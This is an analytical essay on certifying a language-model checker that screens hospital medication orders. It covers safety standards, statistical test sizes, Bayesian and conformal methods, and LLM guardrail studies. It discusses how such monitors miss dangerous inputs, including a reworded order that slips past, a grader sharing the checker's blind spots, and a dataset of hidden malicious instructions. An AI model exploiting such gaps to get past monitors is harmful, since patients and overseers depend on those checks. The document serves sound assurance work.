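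Suppose first that the checker is the only barrier. Any order it passes goes straight to the dispensary, so the checker is at level A1 and needs a full set of class II requirements. Under TR 5469, the required level of safety doesn't depend on whether a system contains AI, so the hospital can't relax its target on the grounds that the component is new.

Now suppose conventional software checks each dose against a table of limits and decides what to block. Each night the language model reads the day's orders and reports cases the software seems to have mishandled, such as an allergy a doctor recorded only in free text. The model can't release or block anything, so it is a diagnostic at level A2. The report adds that the assessment can depend on how important the diagnostic is. If the hospital has no other way to discover that its dose table is wrong, an error the model fails to report could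 remain for months.

In a third arrangement, the dose software and a pharmacist check every order and together miss one dangerous order in 1,825, which already meets the hospital's target of one leak a year. The hospital then puts the checker ahead of both. If the checker misses 10% of dangerous orders, about 183 a year reach the other checks instead of 1,825. Leaks fall to about one every ten years, provided that the other checks work equally well on the orders the checker misses. The checker is at level C. The report's example of that level is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act.

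To keep the checker at level C, the hospital must keep claiming one leak a year in its safety case. If it claims one every ten years, acceptable risk depends on the checker, which moves to A1. Acceptable risk can also come to depend on the checker without anyone editing the safety case, if pharmacists trust the checker enough to stop reading the orders it passes. If the dose software alone misses one dangerous order in 20, about nine of the 183 would then get through each year, leaving the hospital worse off than before it bought the checker.

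The usage level therefore depends on what people rely on, and the same software can be at any of the three levels. A supplier can't truthfully advertise a checker as "level C" without knowing how the hospital will use it.

### Whether a language model is class II or class III

TR 5469 classifies the parts of an AI system separately. The libraries that do a neural network's arithmetic can be class I, because programmers can review them like other code. Deep-learning models are more likely to be class II or III, and the report doesn't specify which.

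For class II, the report divides the work into three stages: acquiring data, training the model on them, and producing outputs. At each stage, developers name the properties they need, choose methods for showing them, and set criteria for accepting the results. For the checker, this might look as follows:

- For the data, the property is coverage of every drug in the hospital and every known type of prescribing error. Developers count the examples of each and set a minimum.
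- For training, the property is that new examples don't weaken what the model has already learned. Developers rerun the old tests and set a limit on new misses.
- For outputs, the property is that doubtful orders go to a pharmacist. Developers measure misses and false alarms at the chosen threshold.

An overall argument then has to show that meeting these criteria is enough to meet the risk target. The report suggests using an assurance case for this argument.

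A model doesn't belong in class III merely because nobody can explain its decisions. According to the report, many class II systems will probably not be fully explainable either. It advises developers to document how far they can interpret the model and what risks come from the parts they can't interpret.

A hospital could argue that its checker belongs in class II because the checker gives only two verdicts, pharmacists can label test orders, and the hospital can freeze the model and measure how often it misses. An assessor who favours class III could reply that orders arrive in open-ended language and that nobody can list the model's errors in advance. The methotrexate example, in which adding "with breakfast" gets a deadly order through, supports the assessor. A criterion for the number of methotrexate examples in the training data would not have revealed the problem.

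A checker's class probably depends on the particular model and the target. If a hospital builds a checker by prompting a general-purpose model whose supplier discloses little about its training, nobody outside the supplier can examine the first two stages. Such a checker belongs in class III if it is the only barrier. A frozen checker with documented training data and a large set of independent test orders could reasonably be placed in class II. Class II requires methods that achieve the *necessary* risk reduction, so the same checker could qualify for a target of 1 miss in 1,825 but not for SIL 1, where the limit is 4.8 in 100,000.

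If the checker is in class III, the table seems to exclude it even from level C. This is odd, because level C is defined to include AI whose failure isn't critical to acceptable risk. The entry means that nobody knows how to make a class III component reduce risk sufficiently, but at level C the hospital doesn't need it to. A sensible reading is that the hospital may install the checker if it claims no risk reduction for it and shows that the checker doesn't weaken the other checks.

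### Statistical evaluation in TR 5469

Clause 10.2.5 of the report comes closest to a test-based argument for a language model. It accepts that testing gives a confidence interval for the error rate, not a hard upper limit, and that the interval holds as long as the test data are similar enough to the data in real use. The report allows this evidence to help justify both class II and class III technology.

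Standards already use probabilities for hardware that wears out and for software with a long record of use. TR 5469 describes extending the assumptions behind these probabilities to AI as relatively novel. An assessor may therefore accept the statistics for a learned component but have no established rule for how much weight to give them.

The clause also recommends adding more rare but severe events to the test data, so that their share reflects their risk and not just their frequency. Suppose 1% of the hospital's dangerous orders are potentially deadly, and the checker misses 10% of those. A test of 2,000 dangerous orders sampled from ordinary use would include about 20 potentially deadly ones. The checker would miss about two, which is too few for a useful estimate of its miss rate on such orders. If half of the 2,000 were potentially deadly, it would miss about 100.

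The second test overstates the checker's overall miss rate because it contains a far larger share of deadly orders than real use does. The checker misses 5.5% of the orders in the test, which would mean about 100 leaks a year. In real use, the miss probability is 0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 1.1%, which gives about 20 leaks a year, about two of them potentially deadly. The hospital should report the two groups separately, or weight them by their shares in real use before comparing the total with its target.

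### The next editions

According to TR 5469, IEC 61508's entry on AI is under review for future editions of Part 3, in line with the work of the joint ISO and IEC group on AI. IEC's catalogue page for the current edition (IEC 2010) lists a "stability date" of 2026, which means IEC plans to leave the edition unchanged until then. The date doesn't mean that a replacement is ready. Lundteigen's course text, which cites industry guidance from 2026, still treats the 2010 edition as current.

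According to the same text, work to turn TR 5469 into a formal standard is in progress. The planned successor is ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. As a technical specification, it can contain requirements that a supplier has to meet, whereas TR 5469 can only inform an argument. Until an assessor can apply such requirements, a hospital that places its checker in class II has to propose the "appropriate set of requirements" itself and persuade the assessor to accept it.

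### Aviation, road vehicles and EU law

Other industries have taken different routes, and few of their rules forbid learned components outright:

| Rules | Effect on a learned safeguard | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C (aircraft software) | No explicit ban, but a trained model can't meet its main objectives in the usual way | Not mentioned |
| EASA's guidance and proposed rules (aviation) | Set conditions | No dedicated method |
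| ED-324/ARP6983 (aviation) | Sets conditions for a limited range of models | Not the intended use |
| ISO 21448 (road vehicles) | Sets conditions, whatever the technology | Not mentioned |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (road vehicles) | Sets conditions for AI | Not excluded, but no dedicated method |
| Machinery Regulation (EU) | Requires outside assessment of some learned safety components | Covered if they do such a job |
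| AI Act (EU) | Sets conditions for high-risk systems | Covered |

DO-178C shows how a standard can exclude a technology without naming it. Developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to a requirement. They must also show that tests based on the requirements exercise the code. For example, if a program blocks doses above a limit, at least one test must use a dose above the limit and another a dose at or below it. At the strictest level, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

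A neural network can meet the code coverage requirement almost immediately. Its program mainly multiplies and adds numbers, so a single medication order may run nearly every line without showing whether the model recognizes a daily dose of methotrexate. The network fails the traceability requirement more visibly, because a trained model has no individual requirements to trace.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing an alternative. Its 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, and in November 2025 it proposed rules on the trustworthiness of AI. Under this approach, developers define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and test how well the model generalizes to new cases. The joint industry standard drafted as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States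 initially covers only models that learn offline from labelled examples. Unlike a model that reads instrument images, a language model fits that description poorly because it learns most of what it knows by predicting text, even if its developers later train it on labelled medication orders.

ISO 21448 addresses road-vehicle hazards in which nothing has broken but the function isn't good enough for the situation, such as a camera that works as designed and still fails to recognize a pedestrian. The missed methotrexate order is the same kind of hazard. Under the standard, developers look for dangerous situations they don't yet know about, and reduce the risk from both these and the known ones until what remains is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this approach to AI in vehicles and adds requirements for the data, the training and the assurance argument. Neither document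 applies to hospitals, but both give hospital engineers a better model than a standard that treats every failure as a broken part or a coding error.

EU law instead mainly determines who must check the product and what records its maker must keep. The Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A guard that keeps learning in a factory clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a model that was frozen after training, so a cautious manufacturer would ask the assessment body before assuming it doesn't.

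*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* explains that the AI Act covers all types of AI and every sector except the military. A safety component counts as high-risk if it is part of a product that falls under certain EU safety laws and needs an outside assessment. Its provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, control data quality, keep logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties applied to such products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. It is safer for suppliers to plan for the earlier date unless the later one has become law.

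Neither law sets a maximum miss probability. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. If a supplier declared that its checker catches 99% of dangerous orders, the hospital would still have to work out that about 18 a year would get through, and ask how many test orders the 99% is based on.

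## How many tests a failure-rate claim needs

A supplier that claims its checker catches 99% of dangerous orders can support that claim with 299 test orders, if the checker catches every one. The hospital's target of one leaked order a year requires about 5,470. Both figures come from a short calculation that nuclear engineers have used for decades.

### A test without a miss

Suppose the checker's true miss probability is *p*. It catches one randomly chosen dangerous order with probability 1 − *p*, and it catches *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A bad checker can therefore pass a test by luck. The hospital wants the chance of that to be at most α, which is 5% if it asks for 95% confidence. The bad checker with the best chance of passing is one that only just fails the target, so the hospital uses the target as *p* and solves for *n*:

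$$(1-p)^n = \alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With *p* = 1/1,825, this is −2.996 divided by −0.000548, or about 5,470. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so at 95% confidence *n* is roughly 3 divided by *p*. Conversely, after *n* tests without a miss, the upper bound on the miss probability is about 3 divided by *n*.

The table applies the rule to the hospital's target and to the SIL limits for frequent demands. It also gives the number of tests needed if the checker misses one or two orders during testing.

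| Target | Tests with no miss | With one miss | With two misses | Years the hospital takes to produce the orders for a test with no miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leak a year | 5,470 | 8,660 | 11,490 | 3 |
| SIL 1 | 62,400 | 98,800 | 131,200 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 624,000 | 988,000 | 1.3 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 6.2 million | 9.9 million | 13 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 62 million | 99 million | 131 million | 34,000 |

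Each of these tests is a dangerous order. The hospital can use the 995 harmless orders a day to measure false alarms, but not misses. To collect 5,470 dangerous orders from ordinary use, pharmacists would have to search through about 1.1 million drafts.

*A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) lists five assumptions that IEC 61508 attaches to this kind of calculation. The tests must have the same distribution as real demands, no test's result may depend on another's, testers must be able to detect every failure, there must be more than 100 tests, and no test may fail.

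### When the checker misses a test order

One miss doesn't have to end the test. If the hospital allows up to *k* misses, it needs enough tests that a checker right at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of missing *k* or fewer:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} \le 0.05$$

For the one-leak target, the first miss adds about 3,200 tests and the second about 2,800.

Allowing a few misses makes a good checker less likely to fail by chance. If no misses are allowed in 5,470 orders, a checker with half the permitted miss probability has only a 22% chance of passing, and one with a tenth of the permitted probability still fails about a quarter of the time. If the hospital instead plans 11,490 tests and accepts up to two misses, the checker with a tenth of the permitted probability passes 97% of the time, and a checker right at the limit still has only a 5% chance.

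The hospital has to choose the number of permitted misses before it starts testing. Suppose it plans 5,470 tests, sees one miss and only then decides to go on to 8,660. A checker whose failure rate is right at the limit can now pass with either no misses in 5,470 tests or one in 8,660, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

If developers fix the model and run the same 5,470 orders again, a clean result doesn't support the claim, however good the fix. If the checker has 100 blind spots like the one for methotrexate "with breakfast", and each accounts for one dangerous order in 20,000, its miss probability is 0.5%, or about nine leaks a year. A test of 5,470 orders would reveal about 24 of the blind spots. If the developers repair all 24 without breaking anything else, the checker passes every test order, but it still has 76 blind spots and leaks about seven orders a year. The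 rule assumes that testers drew the orders without regard to the checker's weaknesses, which is no longer true once the developers have fitted the checker to those orders.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that only a long run without failures afterwards seems to give confidence in a fix. This is especially relevant to a language model, because retraining it on methotrexate orders may change how it handles insulin.

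After correcting a problem found in testing, engineers in the nuclear industry start again with new tests. Kuball (2024), in *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety*, describes how the energy company EDF tested a device that should raise an alarm when strain readings change too quickly. In more than 3,000 tests of about a minute each, the device failed to respond to some changes just beyond the limit, because it rounded a time setting down to the nearest five seconds, which was undocumented. The engineers changed the configuration to allow for this and ran a fresh set of tests, which the device passed.

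A stricter approach is to keep the failure on the record and assume the fix achieved nothing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives figures for an assessor who wants to be about 99% sure that a system will handle its next 46 demands without failing. If the assessor starts out treating every failure probability as equally likely, they need 4,602 tests if none fails, 9,229 if one fails and 13,855 if two fail. Keeping the failure on the record always requires more testing than starting again, but it protects the assessor if the fix didn't work.

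In practice, the checker needs at least a new set of orders for each attempt. The old orders remain useful for regression testing. The hospital should keep a reserve of orders that the developers have never seen, because each failed attempt uses up about 5,470 of them.

### The acceptance test at Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, has a computer-based primary protection system that shuts down the reactor when something goes wrong. Engineers ran the final version of its software through 5,000 simulated demands. Bishop and Povyakalo report that the tests were meant to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 demands at 99% confidence, the level that Britain's nuclear regulator recommends.

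At 99% confidence, the rule requires 4,603 tests without a failure, so 5,000 left a small margin. With no failures in 5,000 tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.92 in 1,000. A single failure would have raised the bound to about 1.3 in 1,000, which is over the limit.

The system suits this kind of test unusually well. Every simulated accident should lead to a shutdown, so testers can tell whether the software has failed. The system also normally resets after each shutdown, so one test hardly affects the next. Even so, the engineers tested only one of the four hardware divisions that vote on whether to shut down, according to *Optimising the Reliability that can be Claimed for a Software-based System* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022).

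Testing was only part of the case. Welbourne, in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*, puts the total effort to demonstrate the software's integrity at 250 person-years for about 100,000 lines of code. That effort included reviewing documents and code, and checking that the program installed on the computers matched the source code. The station's protection as a whole also had to be far more reliable than one failure in 1,000. The requirement was one in 10 million, according to Littlewood and Strigini (2011) in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. The station therefore has a secondary protection system, which UK Parliament's *Sizewell B* describes as not computer-based.

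Other nuclear projects have run larger and smaller tests:

- At Dungeness B, another English station, 395 tests without a failure gave at least 98% confidence that the important parts of a new data processing system fail less than once in 100 demands, as Gough and Kuball (2014), in *Application of Statistical Testing to the Data Processing and Control System*, report.
- At Darlington in Canada, engineers demonstrated about 10,000 successful shutdowns in response to random simulated accidents. By the rule, this supports a limit of 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. Welbourne understands the claim for each of the plant's two shutdown systems to be about 1 in 10,000, so part of it has to rest on the analysis of the code.
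- For Hinkley Point C, under construction in England, EDF's 2017 plans proposed 50,000 tests on the final software release, according to the University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*. If none fails, the bound at 99% confidence will be about 1 in 10,900.

A test as large as Sizewell B's would almost be enough for the hospital. If the checker caught all 5,000 dangerous orders, the hospital could claim with 95% confidence that there would be at most 1.1 leaks a year. But it would lack the 250 person-years of evidence that Sizewell B had about how its software works, because most of the methods that produced that evidence depend on reading a program.

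### Why testing can't show extremely low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 set out the limits of this approach. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who knows only that a program has run for some time without failure. The observer should give only even odds that the program will run that long again before it fails. To give even odds on a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch the program run for a billion hours without failure.

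Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider aircraft software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software would fail on average once in about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of about 114 years for the first failure.

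Developers can't avoid the wait by fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement, because testing first finds the faults that cause frequent failures, and the rest take much longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from published data on a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as its developers removed six faults. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to find. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

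Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely have to act and that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could demonstrate even the aircraft target in about 16 days. They set the exception aside because flight software handles ten or more inputs a second.

The medication checker, with five demands a day, comes much closer to the exception. If it takes two seconds to read an order, 100 copies could work through the 62 million tests for SIL 4 in about two weeks. Finding enough test orders is harder, because the hospital produces only 1,825 dangerous orders a year and someone has to confirm that each one is dangerous. Writing artificial orders is faster, but they support the claim only as far as they resemble real ones. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that inexpensive simulation had made very long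 tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the method of recognizing a failure now mattered more.

Engineers often cite the two researchers as saying that nobody can demonstrate a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They replied in 2011 that they had never set such a number, and that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. For the hospital, the limits might look like this:

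- It could demonstrate one leak a year by collecting dangerous orders for three years, or by pooling a year's orders with two similar hospitals.
- SIL 1 would take a year's orders from about 34 such hospitals, which a national health service could perhaps organize.
- SIL 2 would take a year's orders from about 340 hospitals, and SIL 3 and 4 are out of reach.

Tests can show that a checker has a low miss probability only if it does. A checker that missed 3.6% of dangerous orders, the share of flags that failed to reappear in the English medication study, would miss about 197 of the 5,470, and no statistical method could then support the claim. Much weaker claims need far fewer tests. It takes 299 tests with no misses to show that a checker misses fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous orders, and 29 to show that it misses fewer than 1 in 10. These claims may be enough when other checks provide most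 of the protection.

### Counting evidence from before the test

Under the rule for clean tests, a checker that fails its target has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The rule doesn't use what the hospital already knew about the checker or give the probability that the checker meets its target. Bayesian inference does both. An assessor describes their beliefs about the miss probability before testing as a distribution, called a prior, and then updates it with the test results.

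A complete prior specifies how likely every possible miss probability is, and few assessors could justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two statements about the prior and assumes the worst about the rest of it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reviews the basic method.

1. The assessor states a belief. Here, they are 80% confident that the miss probability is at most 5 in 100,000, about eleven times better than the target.
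2. Many priors agree with that statement, so the method looks for the one that gives the least confidence after a clean test. The 80% could lie anywhere between 0 and 5 in 100,000. The worst place is exactly 5 in 100,000, where a clean test is least likely.
3. The other 20% could lie anywhere above that. The worst place is just over 1 in 1,825. A checker there fails the target but is the hardest to expose. If the 20% lay at 1 in 10, a few dozen clean tests would almost rule it out.
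4. The assessor updates this worst-case prior. Write θ for the 80%, ε for 5 in 100,000 and *b* for 1 in 1,825. After *n* tests without a miss, the confidence that the checker meets the target is at least:

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

The better checker would have an 86% chance of passing 3,130 tests without a failure, and the worse one an 18% chance. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, gives 0.684 and 0.036, and 0.684 is 95% of the total. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that it has the better checker, after about 2,300 fewer tests than the plain rule requires.

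The saving depends heavily on the first step:

| Confidence before the test that the miss probability is at most 5 in 100,000 | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5,910 |
| 60% | 5,100 |
| 80% | 3,130 |
| 90% | 1,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

The hospital needs more tests than under the plain rule if the assessor starts out less than about 56% confident in the claim. It needs none if the assessor starts out 95% confident, because that assumes the conclusion.

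### What could justify 80% confidence

The assessor could try to get the 80% from earlier tests. By the plain rule, 80% confidence that the miss probability is below 5 in 100,000 requires about 32,200 tests without a miss. A hospital with that many results wouldn't need the shortcut, because it would have many times more than its own target requires.

The supplier's past successes might also count as evidence. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for someone who starts with no opinion about a development method and sees it succeed *n* times out of *n*. The expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the supplier's last three checkers all had miss probabilities of at most 5 in 100,000, the expected chance that the new one does too is 4/5. However, showing with 95% confidence that the earlier checkers met that bound would have taken about 60,000 tests without a miss for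 each one. The new checker would also have to be similar to the earlier ones in every way that matters, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no measure of similarity between software products.

A record of use in other hospitals is weaker evidence than it looks because failures are under-reported. Good development practice is hard to translate into a failure rate. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still didn't agree on what following the practices for a given safety integrity level (SIL) implies about a system's actual reliability.

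The best source of strong priors is the chance that a program has no faults at all, but this source isn't available for language models. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, an assessor is 70% confident that a reactor protection system has no faults.

With this method, a single miss also reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero. The assessor's 80% allows for a checker that never misses, so the worst-case prior for this result puts the whole 80% at a miss probability of 0, which one miss rules out. Further clean tests can't restore the confidence unless the assessor states another belief, for example that the miss probability is certainly above 1 in a million. Salako and Muhammad found a similar effect when they calculated the chance that software will handle its future demands. They defend the result because the assessor's few stated beliefs don't rule out the worst case.

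The Bayesian method makes an assessor's assumptions visible. An engineer who accepts a product after 3,000 tests "because the supplier is good" also relies on a prior, but doesn't state it, so nobody can challenge it. However, Salako and Muhammad concede that for very demanding targets, the few beliefs an assessor states will strongly influence the answer. The hospital should base its claim on 5,470 tests and treat the Bayesian figure as a supplement, unless it has unusually good evidence for the 80%.

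### Twenty rewordings of each order

Dangerous orders are scarce, so testers may use a language model to produce more. If they write 274 scenarios, such as methotrexate prescribed daily or penicillin prescribed to an allergic patient, and have the model reword each one 20 times, they get about 5,500 test orders. These provide much less evidence than 5,500 independent orders would, because a checker that recognizes one version of an order will probably recognize most of the others.

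Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation, ρ. When misses are rare, a correlation of 0.5 means that if the checker misses one version of an order, it has about a 50% chance of missing any other version. For *N* tests in groups of *m*, the effective number of independent tests is about:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 20 versions and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 5,470 orders provide as much evidence as about 520 independent ones. The bound on the miss probability rises from 1 in 1,825 to about 1 in 174, and the hospital can claim only that the checker misses no more than ten or eleven orders a year. The formula, which is exact for the uncertainty of an average miss rate, is only approximate for a test with no misses, but it gives the right scale.

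Adding more versions of a scenario hardly helps. Five versions count as 1.7 independent tests, 20 count as 1.9, and no number counts as more than 2. To make up the shortfall with 20 versions of each scenario, the testers would need about 2,870 scenarios instead of 274.

The hospital also can't estimate the correlation from a test without misses, since there are no misses to compare. The testers could estimate it from an older version that missed more orders, but that estimate may not apply to the current one. It is safer to count only scenarios, not rewordings, which assumes a correlation of 1. Rewordings are still useful for finding faults like the one with methotrexate.

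When test results may not be independent, more clean tests can lower an assessor's confidence. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who starts with 75% confidence that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and who suspects that test results may be linked. As clean tests accumulate, the assessor's guaranteed confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 first rises and then falls, because a very long run without failures starts to suggest that the tests are too easy or that failures are going unnoticed. This doesn't happen if the system might be completely free of faults, which would also explain a perfect record. That explanation doesn't apply to a language model, so an assessor who sees 50,000 clean results should examine the test closely.

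### A grader that overlooks misses

The hospital also has to recognize a miss. The pharmacists can't easily read 1.1 million drafts, so they may use another language model to check every draft that the checker passes and flag the dangerous ones. Developers often automate this kind of work, as in the *TRACE* comparison of guard models.

Suppose the grader notices a share *d* of the checker's misses. A dangerous order then leads to a reported miss with probability *p* × *d*, and a clean report puts a bound on that product. At 95% confidence, the bound on the miss probability itself is about:

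$$p \le \frac{3}{n\,d}$$

If the grader detects 80% of misses, 5,470 tests without a reported miss support a claim of 1.25 leaks a year, and the hospital needs about 6,830 such tests to support a claim of one. If the grader detects only half, the 5,470 tests support a claim of two leaks a year. False reports of misses do less damage, since a pharmacist can check each reported miss and dismiss the false ones.

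The hospital also has to measure *d*, which adds uncertainty. The pharmacists could mix 59 known misses into the grader's work. If the grader finds all 59, they can be 95% confident that it finds at least 95% of misses like those. But the 5% chance of being wrong about the grader and the 5% chance of being wrong about the checker may add up to 10%. To keep the total at 5%, the hospital can allow 2.5% for each. Finding all 59 misses then supports the claim that the grader finds at least 94% of such misses, and the hospital needs about 7,160 clean tests of the checker.

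This works only if the known misses resemble the checker's real ones. Two language models may have learned from much the same text and share the same gaps. If neither recognizes that "with breakfast" means every day, the grader will report no problem however many such orders the test contains. A set of 59 textbook errors, such as tenfold overdoses, wouldn't reveal the shared gap. Pharmacists could read a random sample of the passed orders, but a checker that just meets the target lets through only about one dangerous order in 365,000 drafts. A sample of 10,000 would have less than a 3% chance of including a dangerous order.

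## When test results apply to real use and to later versions

The 5,470 clean tests apply to one checker and one mix of orders. Every bound in the previous section assumes that testers drew the orders at random from the operational profile and tested the same checker the hospital uses on its wards. The miss probability is that checker's average over the profile, so it can change if the checker or the mix of orders changes.

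### How a 1% miss probability grows

Suppose a checker misses 1% of dangerous orders in a well-run test. At that rate, it would miss about 18 of the hospital's 1,825 dangerous orders a year. The hospital then opens a transplant clinic, whose drugs were not in the test, and takes over a smaller hospital that records allergies in another language. The table assumes that the yearly total of dangerous orders stays the same.

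| Change | Share of dangerous orders affected | Miss probability on those orders | Overall miss probability | Leaks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1% | 18 |
| New drug class | 5% | 40% | 2.95% | 54 |
| New language | 20% | 25% | 5.8% | 106 |
| Both | 25% | 28% | 7.75% | 141 |

The checker is exactly the same in all four rows, and it still misses 1% of the orders that the test covered.

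A stricter claim is easier to undermine. If the hospital claims that at most one dangerous order a year will get past the checker, and it knows nothing about how the checker handles a new drug class, it has to allow for the checker missing every dangerous order in that class. Two such orders a year would then be enough to undermine the claim.

The test orders may also be unrepresentative from the start. A hospital with too few dangerous orders to test on might take some from its incident reports, but these contain only the errors that somebody noticed. Most of the reports also record mistakes by doctors, and an AI assistant may make different ones.

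The Bureau of Indian Standards technical report distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the relationship between input and correct output changes. The transplant drugs are an example of data drift. Concept drift would occur if a regulator halved the maximum dose of a sleeping drug for patients over 75. The assistant would draft the same orders, but some of them would now be dangerous. Rerunning the old test wouldn't reveal the problem, because pharmacists labelled the test orders under the old limit.

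### Testing severe cases more often than they occur

The earlier example followed the report's advice to include severe events in proportion to their risk. Potentially deadly orders made up half of the 2,000 orders in the test, but only 1% of dangerous orders in real use. Half is roughly the right share if the hospital considers missing one of these orders 100 times as bad as missing any other dangerous order.

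To get back to the miss probability in real use, testers give each test order a weight *w*, its group's share in real use divided by its share in the test:

$$\hat q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i m_i$$

Here *m* is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. A potentially deadly order has a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02, and any other order has a weight of 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98. The checker missed 100 potentially deadly orders and 10 others, so the weighted total is 2 + 19.8 = 21.8. Dividing by 2,000 gives about 1.1%, as before.

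The hospital gives up some precision on the overall figure to learn more about the deadly orders. Increasing the number of deadly orders in the test from 20 to 1,000 reduces the typical error in their estimated miss rate from about 6.7 percentage points to 0.9. The typical error in the overall figure rises from 0.23 to 0.31 points because the test contains fewer ordinary orders.

The hospital can also reweight old results when the mix of orders changes. If deadly orders rise from 1% to 3% of the total, the miss probability becomes 0.03 × 0.10 + 0.97 × 0.01, or 1.27%. That means about 23 leaks a year, five or six of them potentially deadly. Reweighting can't give a miss rate for the transplant drugs, since the test contained none.

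### Setting the threshold with conformal risk control

So far the threshold has been fixed before the test. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a way to choose it from the data, so that the expected miss rate stays at or below a chosen level α. The hospital sets aside *n* dangerous orders that played no part in training and records the checker's score for each. Let *M(t)* be the number that would get through at a threshold of *t*. The hospital uses the highest threshold that satisfies:

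$$\frac{M(t)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

As a precaution, the extra 1 in the numerator counts the next, unseen order as a miss. With 999 orders and a level of 1%, at most nine may get through, so the hospital sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score.

This works because, if nothing distinguishes the next dangerous order from the 999 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when they are all ranked by score. It gets through only if it takes one of the lowest ten places, so its chance of getting through is 1%. Statisticians call the orders exchangeable if shuffling old and new together would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The argument needs no assumption about how the model works or how its scores are distributed.

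For the target of one leak a year, the formula requires only 1,824 dangerous orders, a third of the 5,470 in the previous section, but it gives a weaker guarantee. If many hospitals each set a threshold from 1,824 orders of their own, they would average one leak a year, but about 37% would have a checker that leaks more than that, and 5% would have one that leaks more than three times a year. A hospital that wants 95% confidence in its own threshold still needs about 5,470 orders.

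Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on software that marks polyps in images of the gut, with a limit of 10% on the share of polyp area missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

The guarantee also doesn't cover false alarms. If one of the 1,824 dangerous orders scores only 0.02, the threshold falls to 0.02 and the checker may block hundreds of harmless orders a day. With fewer than 1,824 dangerous orders, no threshold satisfies the formula, and the method blocks everything by default.

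### Applications to language-model safeguards

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) used the method in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* to set alarm thresholds on the scores of Meta's Llama Guard. In their main experiments, they limited false alarms instead of misses. False alarms stayed within the chosen limits, but Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations in a dataset where testers had tried to provoke harmful answers. A model trained for the task caught nearly all the unsafe cases in another dataset. Calibration can control one kind of error, but the other still depends on how well the scores separate safe from unsafe text.

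*CARE* (2026) uses conformal risk control to flag possibly hallucinated sentences in AI-written summaries of patients' medical records. A related method flags important omissions.

For models that return only a verdict, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, adjust the prompt instead of a threshold. Their software writes candidate prompts and computes an upper confidence bound on each one's miss rate. Among the prompts whose bound is within the target, it chooses the one that passes the most harmless text. This method gives the stronger kind of guarantee, at 90% confidence. It isn't conformal risk control, because prompts have no natural order from strict to loose.

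On a dataset of malicious instructions hidden in documents, their adaptive method produced these results with GPT-5.4 mini:

| Permitted miss rate | Measured miss rate | Harmless cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 78% |
| 20% | 14% | 85% |
| 30% | 18% | 89% |

Every certified prompt stayed within its target on fresh test data, but the targets are very loose by the hospital's standards. A simpler method, which wrote all its prompts in advance, could not certify any of them in 4 of 12 settings.

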